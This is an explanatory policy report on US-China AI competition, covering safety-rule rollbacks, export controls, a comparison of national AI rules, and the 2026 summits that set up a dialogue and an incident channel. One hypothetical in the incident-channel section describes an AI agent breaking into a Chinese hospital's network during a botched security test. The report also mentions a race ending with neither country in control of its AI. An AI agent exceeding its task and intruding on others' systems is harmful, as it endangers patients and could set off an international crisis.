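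Beliefs about a decisive advantage have also been wrong before. Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century convinced European leaders that the side that attacked first would win, so in 1914 they had a reason to strike early. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

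## What does the race framing do to safety rules and to talks between the two governments?

If officials believe that a lead of a few months could decide the contest, a safety rule that delays development by two months looks dangerous. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments drop or postpone safety rules for fear that a rival will get ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he argues that when both countries do this, both end up less safe.

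### The argument against racing without rules

Officials who accept the sacrifice plan to "win first, tidy up later", and Abiri thinks this makes sense only if three things are true:

1. Developers can turn a few months of extra speed into a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Getting to the frontier first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of hasty release.

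Abiri rejects all three. Against the claim of a lasting lead, Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The exam result exaggerates the convergence, because two models that score near the maximum will look equal even if one is much more capable. Later estimates still put American developers six to nine months ahead, but a lead that short supports Abiri's point that a country would be accepting permanent risks for a temporary advantage.

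There is less evidence that rules do little harm to competitiveness. Most of it comes from environmental regulation, where a review of the research found generally small effects. Carmakers usually have years to prepare for an emissions standard, whereas a two-month testing requirement for AI models would use up a quarter of an eight-month lead.

The argument about security is the most convincing because many of the dangers cross borders. If both governments stop requiring tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, people in both countries are exposed to misuse of American and Chinese models. Both populations face more danger, and neither government has gained on the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race to the bottom on safety could end with neither country in control of its AI.

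### American rules that failed, and some that passed

American politicians have often used China as an argument against AI rules. Abiri records that Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". President Trump had already revoked Biden's AI order, calling its requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership.

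California's SB 1047, the best-known state bill, is a less clear case because it is hard to show that the race argument decided the outcome. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that AI's importance for American competitiveness and national security called for federal rules instead of state ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but his stated reasons were that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever their use, and could give the public a false sense of security.

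A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The race argument also failed in Congress in 2025. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Race framing has also produced much regulation. Export controls are some of the strictest rules American AI companies face, and officials justify them by the need to stay ahead of China. Fear of China weakens support for testing models before release, but it strengthens support for controlling who can buy the chips that run them.

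### China's rules

China has had binding rules on AI since before ChatGPT appeared, so it is too simple to say that the two governments are racing to deregulate. The rules cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The researcher Emmie Hine writes in *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that the rules are meant to balance economic development with social stability.

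China relaxed its generative AI rules before issuing them in July 2023. According to Abiri, the regulator dropped a draft requirement for blanket pre-release licensing and an unrealistic demand that all model output be accurate. It kept compulsory algorithm filings, security assessments and the duty to follow "core socialist values". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang considers the approach strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

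Abiri admits that the evidence on Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because Chinese officials do not debate these choices in public. Still, the changes suggest that China relaxed the requirements that would have slowed its companies most and kept those that protect the Party's control over information. Governments that fear falling behind seem to weaken the rules they value least, which in Washington under Trump have been safety requirements for developers.

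Chinese developers must register their algorithms and assess their security, and they have stayed within months of the frontier with about a seventh of the compute. That doesn't prove that such rules have no drawbacks, but it makes it harder for American opponents of regulation to argue that any binding rule would lose the race to China.

### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Some people who worry about AI risk want the United States to stay ahead. They argue that a developer can stop to test a dangerous model only if it has a long lead over its rivals, and that chip controls lengthen that lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this argument in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes the time gained by withholding chips as a buffer that democracies can use to build AI more carefully.

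Amodei's position has changed. In 2023 he told Congress that pausing American development would "hand over its power" to adversaries, a remark Abiri cites as an example of the race framing. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, though he still opposes a general pause. In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

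With a lead of six to nine months, the United States could take two to four of these waits before China caught up, if American progress stopped completely during each. Developers could continue other research during a wait, so the lead would last longer. But it is not large, and American leaders would have to decide in advance what to use it for.

The lead over China also does not reduce competition between American companies, which may be only weeks apart. No American company can safely use a national lead of eight months to slow down if its American competitors keep going. A law would slow all of them together, which gives Amodei a good reason to want legislation. One company can do little alone. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. David Sacks,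 who advises Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that a leading company wants rules that suit itself.

The argument therefore depends on a government using the time for safety. Under Trump, the White House has restricted chips while relaxing safety rules, so the controls have provided time without any requirement to use it that way. A future administration could use the lead differently, but only if the United States still had one.

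### Do controls make China less willing to agree?

Chip controls may make an agreement on safety harder to reach. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that the race framing makes the security dilemma worse (Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*). If the United States proposed to pace AI development while withholding chips, a Chinese official could easily see the proposal as an attempt to freeze the American lead. Abiri notes that China, in its 2023 initiative on global AI governance, already warned against frameworks that might hold back its progress.

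Controls do not appear to have prevented talks. A year after the October 2022 chip controls, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety alongside the United States. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024 and later that year agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Xi discussed AI with Trump three days after the United States issued the remote-access rule.

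These agreements, however, asked little of either side. Abiri reads the Bletchley Declaration as making only one firm commitment, which was to meet again. Neither government has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become. The export controls are plausibly part of the reason, but probably not the main one, since Washington would resist such a limit even if it sold China every chip it wanted. China might find a pause attractive because it is behind, but American officials would suspect it of using the pause to catch up.

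### Where the two countries' rules agree

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents to find subjects the two governments could usefully discuss. The documents, most of them from 2023 or later, include laws, official standards and company papers. The researchers left out international declarations to see what each country tells its own people.

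The researchers read each document line by line in its original language and labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of rule they discussed. Two of the researchers then independently graded how far the countries agreed on each subject, and resolved differences in their grades by discussion. They graded agreement as "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if most of it differed.

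| Agreement | Risks | Types of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users lacking information about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Systems failing in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
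| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and compute; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The strong agreement is on the easiest subjects, such as reliability, which almost nobody opposes. Where agreement is moderate, the same word can cover different rules. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while China requires services that could influence public opinion to register, whatever the size of the model. Both are forms of registration, but a chatbot with millions of users and a small underlying model could fall under China's rule and not the American one.

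The two countries differ in a similar way on dangerous capabilities. The question in American documents is whether a model would make it easier for someone to build a biological or chemical weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classed that information with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft removed the reference.

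Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Technical bodies could work separately on the reliability of commercial products, and an industry group that sets standards for labelling AI-generated content could include Chinese companies. They note that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable. Agreement on compute is weak, for example, but that is the subject on which the two governments are in conflict.

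The findings are already dated. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and the American side of the comparison relies heavily on a Biden order that has since been revoked. Two of the Chinese documents are draft laws written by scholars, which the government has not adopted. The comparison is better evidence of what officials and experts in both countries could agree on in 2024 than of what Trump and Xi would accept.

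### What the governments agreed in 2026

AI was one of the main subjects when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On Friday, the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. But late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November, which the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took to mean the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen.

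The Chinese government confirmed both the dialogue and the channel on Saturday. Its statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical to the American one but uses "AI" instead of "SI". According to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, also used "artificial intelligence".

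The fact sheet does not define an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly set a limit on the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

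If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a security test that had gone wrong, Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States and might have only hours to decide how to respond. Xiao expects such cases to become more dangerous as AI systems act faster, because a fault can look like a deliberate act. A channel between the two governments would let American officials explain, but for the Chinese side to believe them, the governments would need to agree in advance who calls, how soon, and what evidence the caller provides. Xiao proposes joint exercises on such scenarios and technical exchanges on how each side tests its models, so that the officials involved know each other before a crisis.

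The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also discussed superintelligence without defining it. The same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). The disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

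A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

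| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Yes, on "super intelligence" | Yes, on "AI" | Both governments' September statements |
| Incident channel | Yes | Yes | Both statements, without defining an incident |
| Guardrails | Trump: "joint guardrails" needed | AI "always under human control" | No details |
| Military decisions | Bessent: humans always involved | Human control of AI in general | No, according to Voice of America |

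"Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer switches on a system that then chooses hundreds of targets, so the two armies could follow very different rules and both honour the Shenzhen understanding. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was narrower and clearer, but outsiders cannot check whether either is being kept.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes analysts who thought the September summit was important, even without breakthroughs, because working groups can stop disputes from escalating. This is a fair argument for the dialogue and the channel. Neither requires a government to give up an advantage, which is probably why two governments that both want to lead in AI could accept them.

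### Rules for the export controls themselves

The AI talks have so far not dealt with the export controls. CSIS thinks the two governments should also negotiate guardrails for how goods get onto a control list, how companies get onto and off the lists of restricted firms, how officials check who uses the goods, and how far the controls apply in other countries. CSIS does not say what the rules would be, but the disputes since 2018 show roughly what each would need.

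A government that added goods to a control list would have to publish the military or security use that justifies the control, give notice before imposing it and review it at set intervals. The American restrictions on ethane in 2025 would have failed this test. China's investigation of imported printers would probably have failed too, if the rule covered imports. But nearly every advanced chip and magnet has some military use, so a loose standard would exclude very little.

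Each government would publish the conduct that led it to list a company, let the company reply, and state what the company must do to be removed. ZTE's 2018 settlement is a partial precedent. If a listing had to rest on a company's own conduct, China would have had little basis for punishing two American rare earth firms over a Pentagon list. The United States would also have to give up some listings or produce evidence that it prefers to keep secret.

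To check how exported goods are used, inspectors would need access to sites such as a Chinese data centre that runs H200 chips or an American factory that buys Chinese gallium. Each government would be reluctant to let in the other's officials, but an independent laboratory or inspection company might be more acceptable. Chips that report their location could reduce the number of visits. Each side could promise faster licences in return for proof that goods stayed in civilian use.

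To limit how far their export controls reach into other countries, the two governments could agree to stop regulating sales between third countries and to set a common minimum share of controlled content, well above China's 0.1 percent, that a foreign-made product must contain before their rules apply. The United States would find such a broad limit very hard to accept, because its chip controls depend on the foreign direct product rule. A narrower limit would let each country control foreign-made goods only when they were going to the other country or its companies. That would protect a Japanese firm selling a magnet module to Germany. But it would leave most of the American chip rules in place while removing the most powerful part of China's suspended October 2025 rules, so China would want something in exchange.

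CSIS also recommends that the United States stop using export controls as bargaining chips and coordinate the ones it keeps with small groups of allies. Neither step needs China's consent. The United States began this coordination in 2024 with a group nicknamed "Wassenaar Minus One", the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement except Russia.

Advance notice is probably the easiest of these rules to agree on. It would give companies time to prepare and negotiators time to object, while leaving both governments free to impose restrictions. But buyers would use the notice period to stockpile, as Chinese firms did with foreign memory chips before December 2024. Both governments would also lose the surprise that gave the affiliates rule and China's October 2025 controls much of their force.
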